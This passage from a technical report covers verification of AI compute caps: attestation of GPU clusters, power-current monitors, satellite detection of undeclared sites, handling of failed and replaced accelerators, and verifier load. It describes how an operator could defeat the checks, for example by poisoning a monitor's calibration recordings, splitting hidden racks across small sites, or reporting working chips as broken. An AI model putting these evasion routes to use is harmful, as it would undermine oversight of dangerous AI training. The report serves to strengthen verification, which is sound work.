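The gateway does limit what those machines can send out. The largest remaining leak is in the text that declared models produce, because small, legitimate variations between runs can hide about 0.1 bits of data per token (a token is a word or part of a word). At 2,000 tokens per second from each of the example's 100,800 accelerators, the leak is 20 megabits per second. At that rate, sending out a secretly trained model of 500 billion 16-bit parameters would take 4.6 days. The leak is about 600 times too slow for the low-bandwidth training between buildings described earlier,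 which needed 12 gigabits per second. Making the models' output exactly repeatable would reduce the leak further.

Cankaya and colleagues don't try to limit secret messages entering the site. The gateway also can't control results that are useful inside the building or that fit into a short message.

### Sensors on declared accelerators

A verifier can also monitor what each declared accelerator does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. Without examples of forbidden work, a program learned what the declared work (inference and idling) looked like and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different.

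The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid short bursts of training between stretches of inference, it caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idling. If that rate held for all the accelerators in the example, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to discard most of them automatically.

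The recordings of declared work are a weak point because the operator controls the GPU while the verifier makes them. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training, in which a training program ran alongside inference, and raised fewer alarms on honest work. A verifier would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and testing the monitor with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed it, because the monitor still caught nearly all of that.

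A current probe on a declared accelerator can't detect an undeclared one in the next rack, but it can still help indirectly. If an operator uses declared and undeclared accelerators together for a secret training run, the probes on the declared ones will show that run. Knowing more about what the declared accelerators are doing also improves the estimate of how much power they should use, so the operator can hide less power use by undeclared ones. However, the example cluster would need 100,800 probes, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs at once.

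### Sites that nobody declared

Methods that need access to a site cannot find missing accelerators that are somewhere else. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters inside known data centres and standalone clusters as separate problems. For standalone clusters, the verifier has no known site to inspect and has to rely on sales records, satellite images, electricity companies and human sources.

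How easily left-out accelerators can be found depends mostly on the size of the site that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to disguise them. A facility that large has cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers but may occupy as little as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site of about 1 megawatt can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits into a 12-metre container.

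The 10-megawatt figure relies on one program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, but four sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment could hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

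The example operator left 280 racks off its register to stay below the EU threshold. At one site, they would draw about 36 megawatts and be easy to detect. Spread over five sites, each group of 56 racks would draw 7.3 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, and the five groups could still train one model together over ordinary fibre.

Electricity records are less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of that size. A single GB200 rack draws about 130 kilowatts, similar to many ordinary businesses. An operator with its own generators wouldn't appear in the records.

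### Errors that coincide

Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If sampling misses a hidden group 5% of the time, another method misses it 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images and electricity records independent, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

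Failures are more likely to coincide inside a site. If the operator supplies both the floor plan and the wiring diagram, a room left out of them can be missing from both the inspectors' sample and the list of power feeds. Meters can share an error too. If the meters in the four example buildings had independent 5% errors, the combined margin would typically be about 2,500 accelerators, because some errors cancel out. If all the meters had the same manufacturing fault, the margin would be the full 5,000.

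The next table covers several places where 14 undeclared racks, or 1,008 accelerators, could be hidden. It assumes an inspection of 298 slots and a 5% error in the power estimate.

| Where the racks are | Slot inspection | Site power | Gateway | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a declared hall | 95% chance of discovery | Too few to notice | Limits what they can send out | Show a gap if the operator bought them openly |
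| In a hidden room on the site's power supply | Misses them | Too few to notice | Limits what they can send out | Same |
| In a hidden room with its own generator and fibre | Misses them | Misses them | Misses them | Same |
| In a rented warehouse | Misses them | Misses them | Misses them | Same |

Sales records are the only method in the table that doesn't depend on where the racks are, so smuggling, which keeps accelerators out of those records, weakens verification more than any single way of hiding them inside the declared site. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator will choose the hiding place where discovery is least likely, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Tighter inspections of the declared site are of limited value if nobody is looking for accelerators elsewhere.

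Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The taps and sensors can't find undeclared clusters by themselves, so the proposal combines them either with a system that tracks chips from the factory onward or with tamper-proof servers that won't run unapproved work. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet.

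The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner, and they cover both kinds of hiding place. A secret cluster needs builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants as well as AI engineers. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, without counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informant. It is unclear how well this would work against a state that picks a small, loyal team, and fewer people may know about a secret cluster as AI takes over more of the engineering.

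## Coping with failed and replaced devices

A declared accelerator can also stop responding because it has broken. The verifier cannot distinguish a crashed accelerator from a working one whose operator is blocking the nonce, so it needs rules for how many unresponsive devices to accept, and for how long.

### How often large clusters fail

The best-known figures come from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, the example cluster would have about 48 a day, or one every half hour.

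Other sources give higher rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's study of its research clusters, where jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before failing. That scales to about 300 failures a day in the example. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. It also gives 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, this would mean only about 29 a day at 100,000 GPUs, so even Meta's own figures don't scale in proportion to the number of GPUs.

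ByteDance's figures are harder to use. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the company's ByteRobust system kept 9,600 GPUs training productively for 97% of a three-month period and detected 38,236 explicit failures. If all the failures were on those GPUs, there would have been one every three and a half minutes, so the total probably includes other jobs.

Links fail too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first link failure within half an hour. Some parts keep working but slow down. A slow link would still appear in a switch's list of neighbours but could fail the bandwidth test.

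A software bug can stop a training job and still leave every accelerator in the cluster able to sign a report. When hardware fails, the number of accelerators that can't sign depends on how much hardware each failure removes and how long repairs take. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5%, with many failures needing vendor repair. If these rates apply to servers and a repair takes a week, between 470 and 1,180 of the example's accelerators would be out of service at any time.

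### Why a complete set of answers never arrives

Suppose each accelerator answers a request with probability 0.999, independently of the others. On average, about 101 of the 100,800 are silent. This is roughly what would happen if each of the 48 daily failures removed one accelerator for two days. The chance that all of them answer is

0.999^100,800 ≈ 1.6 × 10^−44.

A protocol that accepts only a full set of healthy answers, as SEDA does, would therefore never accept this cluster.

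If accelerators failed independently, a verifier that tolerated up to 134 silent ones would pass an honest operator about 99.9% of the time. But accelerators often fail together, because a power fault can take out a whole rack. If entire racks fail with probability 0.001, the average number of silent accelerators is still 101, but the verifier has to tolerate 432, or six racks, to pass an honest operator as often.

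### Naming the silent devices and asking again

Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) point out in *Remote Attestation* that most attestation protocols assume a silent device is compromised, which isn't enough in places such as hospitals, where devices have to stay in operation. Ahmadi and colleagues note that some protocols report unresponsive devices separately from unhealthy ones. A cluster verifier needs this distinction and the names of the devices.

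The verifier can then send new nonces to the silent accelerators after a minute, an hour and a day. If lost messages were the only problem, an average of 0.1 accelerators would still be silent after a second round. The later rounds help distinguish crashed servers from broken hardware, because crashed servers often respond again after a reboot.

When a test is repeated in rounds, the results no longer describe a single moment, and an operator can exploit the gap between rounds. In the earlier example, the operator sold 20,800 accelerators but kept copies of their keys. In the 40-second memory test, 80,000 accelerators pass and the other 20,800 appear not to respond. If the verifier retests only those 20,800, the operator can use its idle chips and the copied keys to answer for them, and all 100,800 pass. The verifier should therefore repeat such a test for every accelerator and never combine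 answers from different rounds.

### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature is a single signature that any t of n devices can produce together. Suppose three devices share a BLS key so that any two can sign. Someone picks the secret key x and a random number a, then gives the devices the shares x + a, x + 2a and x + 3a. Each device signs the message with its own share. If the third device is broken, the other two signatures are enough:

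2·S_1 − S_2 = (2(x + a) − (x + 2a))·H(m) = x·H(m).

This is the signature the full key would have produced. Larger groups replace the straight line x + a·z with a polynomial of degree t − 1. With t = 100,000, one short signature would prove that at least 100,000 of the example's 100,800 shares took part, and the cluster could still produce it with up to 800 accelerators broken.

The scheme assumes that a trusted party distributes the shares, or that the devices create them jointly through a further protocol. It also hides which devices signed, so the operator could leave out the same 800 working accelerators every time. A replaced device's share remains valid until the remaining devices receive new ones. At 48 replacements a day, 800 retired shares would accumulate in 17 days. An ordinary combined BLS signature with a list of exceptions suits a cluster better, because it tolerates the same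 failures and shows which devices are missing.

### Heartbeats that record absence

Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, in *DARPA*, use absence to detect physical attacks. They assume that extracting a key by opening a device means taking it offline for some time, typically hours to weeks. Their protocol works like this:

1. At fixed intervals, every device sends its neighbours a signed message with the time, called a heartbeat.
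2. Each neighbour checks the heartbeat, logs it and passes it on, until every device has it.
3. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the other devices log its sender as absent.
4. At the next attestation, the verifier collects the logs.

If heartbeats are t seconds apart, clocks differ by up to δ seconds and delivery takes up to d seconds, a device can be away for at most t + 2δ + d seconds without missing a heartbeat. If heartbeats are ten minutes apart and δ and d are each one second, the limit is 603 seconds. The guarantee requires at least one device that the attacker never captures, and clocks that software can't change.

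In simulations with slow radio links, a round took about 13 seconds for 1,000 devices. The example cluster would need about 10 billion deliveries per round, because every accelerator has to receive every other's heartbeat. A faster version of DARPA replaces the detailed logs with a flag that records only whether any device was ever absent, so a single failed accelerator sets it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge these false alarms and leave majority voting and several witnesses per device to future work. A cluster's accelerators could send their heartbeats straight to the verifier, which would cut the traffic to 100,800 messages per round and still identify the absent accelerators.

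*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) uses a secret group key as the heartbeat. One device creates a new key each period, and the others need the current key to obtain the next. A device that is offline for a whole period can't rejoin until the owner enrols it again. The period can be at most half the time a physical attack takes. If an attack takes a day, the key can change every 12 hours, and a ten-minute reboot won't lock a device out.

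The reports can identify devices only if fewer than half of the devices are compromised, and the verifier rejects any report that covers fewer than half of them. This threshold protects against a dishonest majority, but it would be far too loose as an allowance for failures, because 50,400 of the example's accelerators could be missing without the verifier rejecting the report.

A device's absence is also weaker evidence of an attack in a GPU cluster, because repairs regularly take accelerators offline for days. The operator can use a repair as cover for extracting a key. When an accelerator comes back, the verifier should treat its key as possibly stolen until the chip passes a test that doesn't depend on the key, such as the physical fingerprint check.

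### Consensus among changing neighbours

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for drones and other devices that move in and out of range. Each device keeps a table with two bits for every device in the network, where 10 means healthy, 00 compromised and 11 unknown. At a scheduled time, each device checks its own software and records the result, leaving every other device marked as unknown. It then repeatedly broadcasts its table and merges the tables it receives into its own with a bitwise AND.

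Merging 11 (unknown) with 10 (healthy) gives 10, so a healthy report replaces an unknown status. Merging 10 with 00 (compromised) gives 00, so a healthy report can't erase a compromised one. After enough exchanges the tables match, and the verifier can request the result from any device. Each table would take about 25 kilobytes for the example cluster.

In a simulated network of 8,196 moving devices, 95% of the devices learned the status of 95% of the reachable ones in less than 70 seconds. If the verifier stopped at that level of coverage, up to 5,040 of the example's accelerators could still be "unknown" only because their status hadn't reached it yet. PADS also assumes a fixed set of devices, so it can handle a missing device but not a replacement. Ambrosin and colleagues defer support for devices joining and leaving to future work.

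The tested version uses one secret key for all devices. An operator that extracted it could mark a sold accelerator as healthy if no honest device had reported otherwise. The operator could also make its cluster look smaller than it is, because the merging rule lets a single forged 00 override every honest 10. Individual keys would limit the damage but require more computation. Even then, an operator with one extracted key could forge other devices' entries, because each device authenticates its whole merged table. To prevent that, every device would have to sign its own entry, which would make the tables much larger.

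Meta's training software also uses a consensus service. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, and the service determines which groups are healthy. At a scale of 100,000 GPUs, this takes 0.7 seconds. When one GPU fails, its whole group, which can include thousands of GPUs, leaves the job while the other groups continue. A verifier shouldn't use the service's list to determine which GPUs are present, because most of the GPUs in the missing group still work and can sign.

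### Replacing an accelerator

Suppose accelerator 117 fails on a Tuesday and the operator wants to put accelerator 9,004 in its place. The operator and verifier could handle the change as follows:

1. **Report the failure.** The operator gives the identity, position, time and symptoms. The verifier sends one more nonce and records the silence.
2. **Suspend the old identity.** The verifier stops counting 117 but keeps it on a list of absent devices. A later valid report from 117 triggers an inquiry, wherever it comes from.
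3. **Account for the old chip.** It goes into sealed storage, back to the manufacturer or to a witnessed destruction. The manufacturer signs a receipt if it gets the chip back.
4. **Enrol the new chip.** Accelerator 9,004 goes through the same enrolment as the original accelerators, and the verifier compares its identity with the delivery records.
5. **Update the expected links.** If switches sign neighbour lists, 9,004 should replace 117 in the lists of all 18 NVLink switches in the rack. The verifier also runs the bandwidth test between 9,004 and the other 71 accelerators.
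6. **Sign the change.** The operator and verifier both sign one record that retires 117 and admits 9,004, so the register never counts both.

To keep the history intact, each record includes a hash of everything before it:

h_v = H(h_(v−1), change, time).

Neither side can alter an old log entry without changing every later hash. In a later dispute, the verifier can reconstruct which accelerators should have responded on a given day.

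If technicians replace the whole server, four accelerator identities change at once, and three working accelerators may leave the hall with the broken one. The verifier has to track all four. Spares also need to be in the register from the day they arrive. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes keeping four spare servers for 60 in use and replacing a server as soon as its hardware failed. At the same ratio, the example operator would have 6,720 spare accelerators. If these were not registered, the building would contain thousands of undeclared working chips.

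### How much an allowance can hide

Any allowance for broken accelerators also lets the operator report working ones as broken. If the verifier accepts a share q of N accelerators as absent for T days, the operator can use them for up to

q × N × T × 8.64 × 10^19 operations,

assuming that each GB200 GPU runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed. The table gives the results for the example cluster.

| Share allowed to be absent | Accelerators | Operations in 1 day | In 30 days | In 1 year | Time to reach 10^25 |
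|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 | 8.7 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 years |
| 0.5% | 504 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 230 days |
| 1% | 1,008 | 8.7 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 115 days |
| 5% | 5,040 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 23 days |

Real failures use up part of the allowance. With 101 accelerators truly broken, an allowance of 1% leaves room for 907 working ones. That is still a lot, but an honest operator whose repairs take a week might need the full 1%.

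A time limit for each accelerator doesn't help much by itself. If each may be silent for seven days a year, the operator can rotate which ones are silent and keep 1,933 silent at any time. The verifier should also limit the total number of silent accelerator-days.

For a government that tracks exported chips, the danger is that an operator could sell 1,008 accelerators and report them as awaiting repair. A 1% allowance would hide the sale until the verifier asked to see the accelerators.

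### Checking that a broken chip is idle

It can be very hard to establish whether an accelerator is broken. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from invalid numbers or silent errors in calculations. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. An accelerator with such a fault could presumably still sign a valid report, so a valid signature doesn't prove that an operator who reported the fault was lying.

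The verifier only needs to know that the chip isn't in use. The simplest rule would require the operator to move any accelerator that hasn't responded for more than a day from its rack into sealed storage. Inspectors can then check a random sample from the list of absent chips, which is much easier than looking for unlisted chips because the operator has to say where each listed chip is. If 10% of the chips on the list are in use, checking 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

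To get around the one-day rule, the operator would have to keep choosing new accelerators to silence. Hiding 1,008 at a time would mean reporting about 1,008 new failures every day, compared with about 300 expected at the highest failure rate above. If the verifier investigated whenever new failures exceeded 300 a day, the operator could hide at most 300 accelerators this way, minus the real failures.

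When a chip returns from repair, a signed meter could show how much it ran while it was away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could count clock cycles and sign the total to account for training. If accelerator 117's total was 9,000 hours before a two-week absence and 9,003 hours after it, the chip was probably only being tested. A total of 9,330 hours would mean it had run almost the whole time. The total has to survive resets, and NVIDIA's documented attestation results have no field for it. For a chip that never returns, the verifier would need the manufacturer's receipt or an inspector's record of its destruction.

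Large outages need a separate rule, because no sensible allowance covers them. If one of the four buildings stops reporting for a day, its 25,200 accelerators could perform 2.2 × 10^24 operations in that time, more than twice the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. If the operator blames a power failure, the site's electricity meters should show a drop of about 46 megawatts. If the operator blames the connection to the verifier, the accelerators should have kept recording their own state on schedule, and the verifier can collect those records once the connection is restored.

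## Running a verifier for a large fleet

Besides dealing with broken devices, the verifier has to keep up with reports from working ones. Checking the example cluster's 100,800 accelerators every hour produces 28 reports a second, not counting those from servers and switches. Several companies already attest very large fleets of their own and have published descriptions of their methods.

### How cloud companies check their servers

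Microsoft's Azure cloud has millions of servers. Microsoft adds thousands every day, restarts or repairs thousands more, and verifies each one before it takes on customers' work. *Measured boot and host attestation* describes the check. While a server starts, its TPM records a chain of hashes of the software the server loads. An attestation service compares this log with a policy and confirms, for example, that debugging is off. A server that passes gets credentials that no other server can use. A server that fails can't communicate with the rest of the fleet, and can rejoin only after staff investigate the cause.

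Google puts its own Titan security chip in its servers. A server can unlock its network credentials only if Titan finds that it booted the intended software (Google, 2024). Other machines check those credentials before they exchange traffic with the server. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a second check, made just before a server receives work. The job scheduler sends nonces to the server's security chips and compares the signed replies with a list of the exact parts and firmware the server should contain.

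When an Amazon server starts, a controller card verifies its own firmware and then the rest of the server's firmware before it lets the main processors run, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. If the controller's own firmware has changed, the controller can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS removes the server from service. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also lists a service from 2025 that lets customers attest the software on the machines they rent.

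Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices, which do the routine checking of the servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a phone encrypts its request only for servers whose signed measurements match software in a public log. Apple does most of its own checking when it admits a server. It takes detailed images of the components at the factory, seals the server and examines it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) reports that one certificate-issuing session may cover thousands of servers. Each server must pass five checks, and members of three separate teams must take part.

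Google and AWS don't give the size of their fleets in these documents. Microsoft has millions of servers, but that is weak evidence that a verifier could handle hourly reports, because a server that stays up may need few checks. If Azure verified 10,000 new, restarted or repaired servers a day, it would verify about one every nine seconds. With hourly reports, the example cluster's accelerators would send 2.4 million a day.

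### When a service goes down

Google designed its check to keep working when other services fail. Each server stores a signed list of its expected parts. Google sends the keys for authenticating these lists, and records of revoked ones, to the verifying machines in advance. The scheduler can then complete a check without contacting any other service. Microsoft runs an attestation service in every Azure cluster, so a fault in one presumably affects only that cluster.

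A verifier that relied on NVIDIA's remote attestation service would have a single point of failure. NVIDIA says the service can serve data centres with thousands of GPUs without slowing down. The service agreement from NVIDIA (2025) sets a target of 99% availability, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. With hourly checks, the verifier could miss about seven of the month's 720 rounds. Maintenance and gaps shorter than 15 minutes don't count as downtime under the agreement, so the number of missed rounds could be higher.

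An inspectorate would also need a commercial agreement with NVIDIA, because NVIDIA doesn't allow customers to use its research tier in production. The service collects each GPU's unique identity and the IP address of the request, so NVIDIA could learn which GPUs the inspectorate was checking, and when.

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, accepts up to eight GPUs per request. If each of the example's four-GPU servers sent its own request, one round would take 25,200 requests. Intel (2026) warns that Trust Authority issues no result if NVIDIA's attestation service is unavailable, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local verifier that examines the evidence without sending it to NVIDIA's service, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

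A delay matters less to an inspectorate than to a customer who is waiting to send private data. If NVIDIA's service is down, the inspectorate can still send nonces, collect the signed reports on time, and appraise them once the service returns. If its own verifier is down, it can't send nonces or collect reports, so it should run at least two verifiers in different places.

NVIDIA also offers operators Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring whole fleets. A program on each server collects evidence from the GPUs and sends it to the remote attestation service once a day or on demand. Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA developed the product partly from its experience with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. But the software is opt-in and customers install it themselves, so an operator that wanted to hide 280 racks could leave it off the servers in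 those racks.

### The load from the example cluster

The next table adds the other devices in the example cluster, assuming that every network card and switch can sign a report and that each InfiniBand switch has 64 ports.

| Devices | Reports per round | Reports per second, if hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,800 | 28 |
| Servers, one report each | 25,200 | 7 |
| NVLink switch trays, six reports each | 75,600 | 21 |
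| Network cards, one per accelerator | 100,800 | 28 |
| InfiniBand switches | 7,875 | 2 |
| **Total** | **310,275** | **86** |

At 10 kilobytes each, the reports total 3.1 gigabytes an hour, or about 7 megabits per second. If each signature takes a millisecond to check, the verifier needs less than a tenth of a processor core. The newer Vera Rubin racks also contain data processing units, which manage network and storage traffic and could add reports.

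A much larger system would still be manageable. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide could attest, hourly checks would produce about 5,600 reports a second, and checking their signatures would occupy about six cores.

### The steps in one check

Checking the signature on a report is only a small part of the verifier's work. For every GPU, it also has to check the certificate chain, look up its revocation status, get the reference values and apply its policy. A sample result from Intel covers three certificate chains per GPU, each with its own revocation status. One chain is for the GPU, and the other two are for the signed files that contain the reference values, one file for the driver and one for the firmware.

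NVIDIA runs separate online services for reference values and certificate status. A verifier that repeated every step for every GPU would contact these two services 504,000 times per round. Most of those requests would return the same answers, because thousands of GPUs run the same software.

The following table covers one round for the accelerators. It assumes one revocation request per chain, four certificates to check below NVIDIA's root, and the same driver and firmware on every GPU.

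| Step | Without caching or batching | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch evidence | 100,800 requests | 1,400 requests, one per rack |
| Check signatures on reports and certificates | 504,000 signatures | 100,800 signatures |
| Check for revocation | 302,400 requests | 100,802 requests, or one list |
| Get reference measurements | 201,600 downloads | 2 downloads per software version |
| Apply policy | 100,800 reports | 100,800 reports |

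Batching reduces the number of connections, but every GPU still has to sign a new report. Caching saves much more work, because the verifier can keep the certificates it checked at enrolment and download the reference files only when the software changes.

Revocation answers are harder to cache safely, because a verifier that reuses one for a day may accept a stolen key for up to a day after NVIDIA revokes it. NVIDIA's results show whether each revocation answer contained a fresh nonce. Google avoids individual requests by distributing a revocation list to its verifying machines, and it can push an urgent update at any time. An outside verifier could ask NVIDIA for a similar list of revoked GPU certificates.

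A verifier can also save work for others who rely on its results. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for cloud clusters in which one attested service checks each machine and issues it a certificate, which customers can check instead of repeating the attestation. Members of a treaty could use the same approach, but they would have to trust the service, and a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has moved the machine since the check.

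### Power failures and updates

The hourly averages assume the checks are spread evenly. After a power failure, thousands of devices restart at about the same time, and an operator or customer may want to attest all of them before work resumes. The table compares normal hourly checks with a restart in which every device in the example cluster reports within one minute. The last three rows cover only the accelerators.

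| Load | Hourly checks | Restart within one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per second | 86 | 5,171 |
| Processor cores for report signatures | 0.09 | 5.2 |
| Requests to NVIDIA per second, nothing cached | 140 | 8,400 |
| Same, with reference files and their status cached | 28 | 1,680 |
| Same, with a revocation list as well | Almost none | Almost none |

The verifier's processors can easily handle the restart, but the online services may not be able to. If those services could answer 1,000 requests a second, the requests from one restart would take more than eight minutes to clear without caching. Some nonces could expire in that time, and the affected servers would then start attestation again and lengthen the queue. Intel recommends that clients retry failed requests, but they should wait a random time first so that they don't all retry together.

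An outside verifier can also choose when to send its nonces, because the operator's jobs don't have to wait for its approval. After a restart, it could spread the checks over an hour. In routine rounds, however, a long interval between checks gives the operator time to change cables or move devices. To collect all 310,275 reports within ten seconds, the verifier would need a connection of about 2.5 gigabits per second and 31 cores to check the signatures. One ordinary server can provide that, which would also be enough for a restart.

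A firmware update causes a different kind of burst, because it gives every GPU a new attestation key and certificate. Checking 100,800 new certificates takes less than two seconds on 64 cores. The greater danger is that every updated GPU fails attestation because the verifier doesn't yet have the right reference values.

Google reports that most attestation failures in its fleet come from bugs in software rollouts. If failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems automatically stop the rollout, alert engineers, and try to reinstall the software on the affected servers. An outside verifier can't stop the operator's rollout, but it can require notice of updates and load the new reference values beforehand. It can also ask the operator to update one rack first, so that a mistake causes 72 failures instead of 100,800.

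The verifier has to accept both the old and the new firmware while the update is in progress. After fixing a serious flaw, Google gives every machine new credentials that work only with the corrected software and revokes the old ones, so machines that haven't updated drop out of the fleet. A verifier enforcing a cap on cluster size shouldn't drop outdated accelerators, because the operator would benefit from a lower count. It should keep counting them and treat a missed update deadline as a violation.

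AWS avoids many restarts by updating its controller cards and hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running. This removes the burst for those components, but an update that changes their measurements would still require new reference values.

### Checking machines that belong to somebody else

A cloud company has good reason to make sure every server in its fleet reports, because a server that avoids attestation gets no work. In a cluster under a cap, the operator assigns the work, so a server that never reports can still train models. A verifier could therefore process every report perfectly and still miss the most important violation, which is training on unreported servers.

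The cloud companies also know what their fleets should contain. Google records each Titan chip's identity during manufacture, in a secure room with no people present. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains that Google's systems later compare the chip with that record. Google also updates each server's list of expected parts after repairs. An outside verifier would have to get this information from the operator or the manufacturer and check it independently. The verifier would also need a legal right to examine any server that failed. Microsoft already has that right because it owns its servers.

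The closest precedent is Apple's use of Google's servers. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some AI requests would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data, it bases software attestation on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. An inspectorate could adopt both ideas. One stolen vendor key would then not be enough to forge the evidence for those components.

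Google had good reason to cooperate, though. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Apple and Google jointly developed open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. Apple also doesn't need to find every GPU that Google owns, because Apple customers' devices won't send data to a server they can't validate. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies haven't disclosed the system's capacity or locations, so the system offers little evidence about scale.

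Another difference is that the operator has physical access to the hardware. Asad and colleagues distrust the cloud company's software and administrators, but they trust whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. For an outside verifier, the operator is the party most likely to attack it that way.

A verifier for many clusters also has to support chips from several companies. It would need separate certificates, reference values, revocation data and software for each vendor's evidence. NVIDIA's services, for example, couldn't appraise a cluster of Google's or Amazon's own accelerators. Google and Amazon also operate the accelerators they design, so the company that vouches for the hardware may be the company under inspection. It is then much less safe to assume that the manufacturer issues certificates honestly, and inspectors would have to do more of the enrolment themselves.

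A cloud company can check each server separately and split the fleet among any number of verifiers. But if GPUs and switches signed lists of their neighbours, the verifier would have to compare both ends of every connection. In the example, it could split that work by rack into 1,400 separate tasks, each covering 1,296 GPU–switch pairs. Checking links between racks and searching for duplicate identities would still require data from the whole cluster.

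The comparisons need little computing power, but both ends of a link have to report at nearly the same time. If the verifier reads a GPU's list at 10:05 and its switches' lists at 10:55, and a technician replaces the GPU in between, the lists won't match, even though each was accurate when its device signed it. At 48 replacements a day, an honest operator would cause about two such mismatches an hour if every replacement fell between the two readings. Reading a whole rack within a few seconds would avoid nearly all of them.

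Caching doesn't help a verifier check how GPUs are connected, because an old list of connections shows only how the cables used to run. Batching doesn't help either, because Intel's service would need at least nine requests of up to eight GPUs each to cover a rack of 72, and the overall result for each batch doesn't show whether GPUs in different batches are connected to each other.
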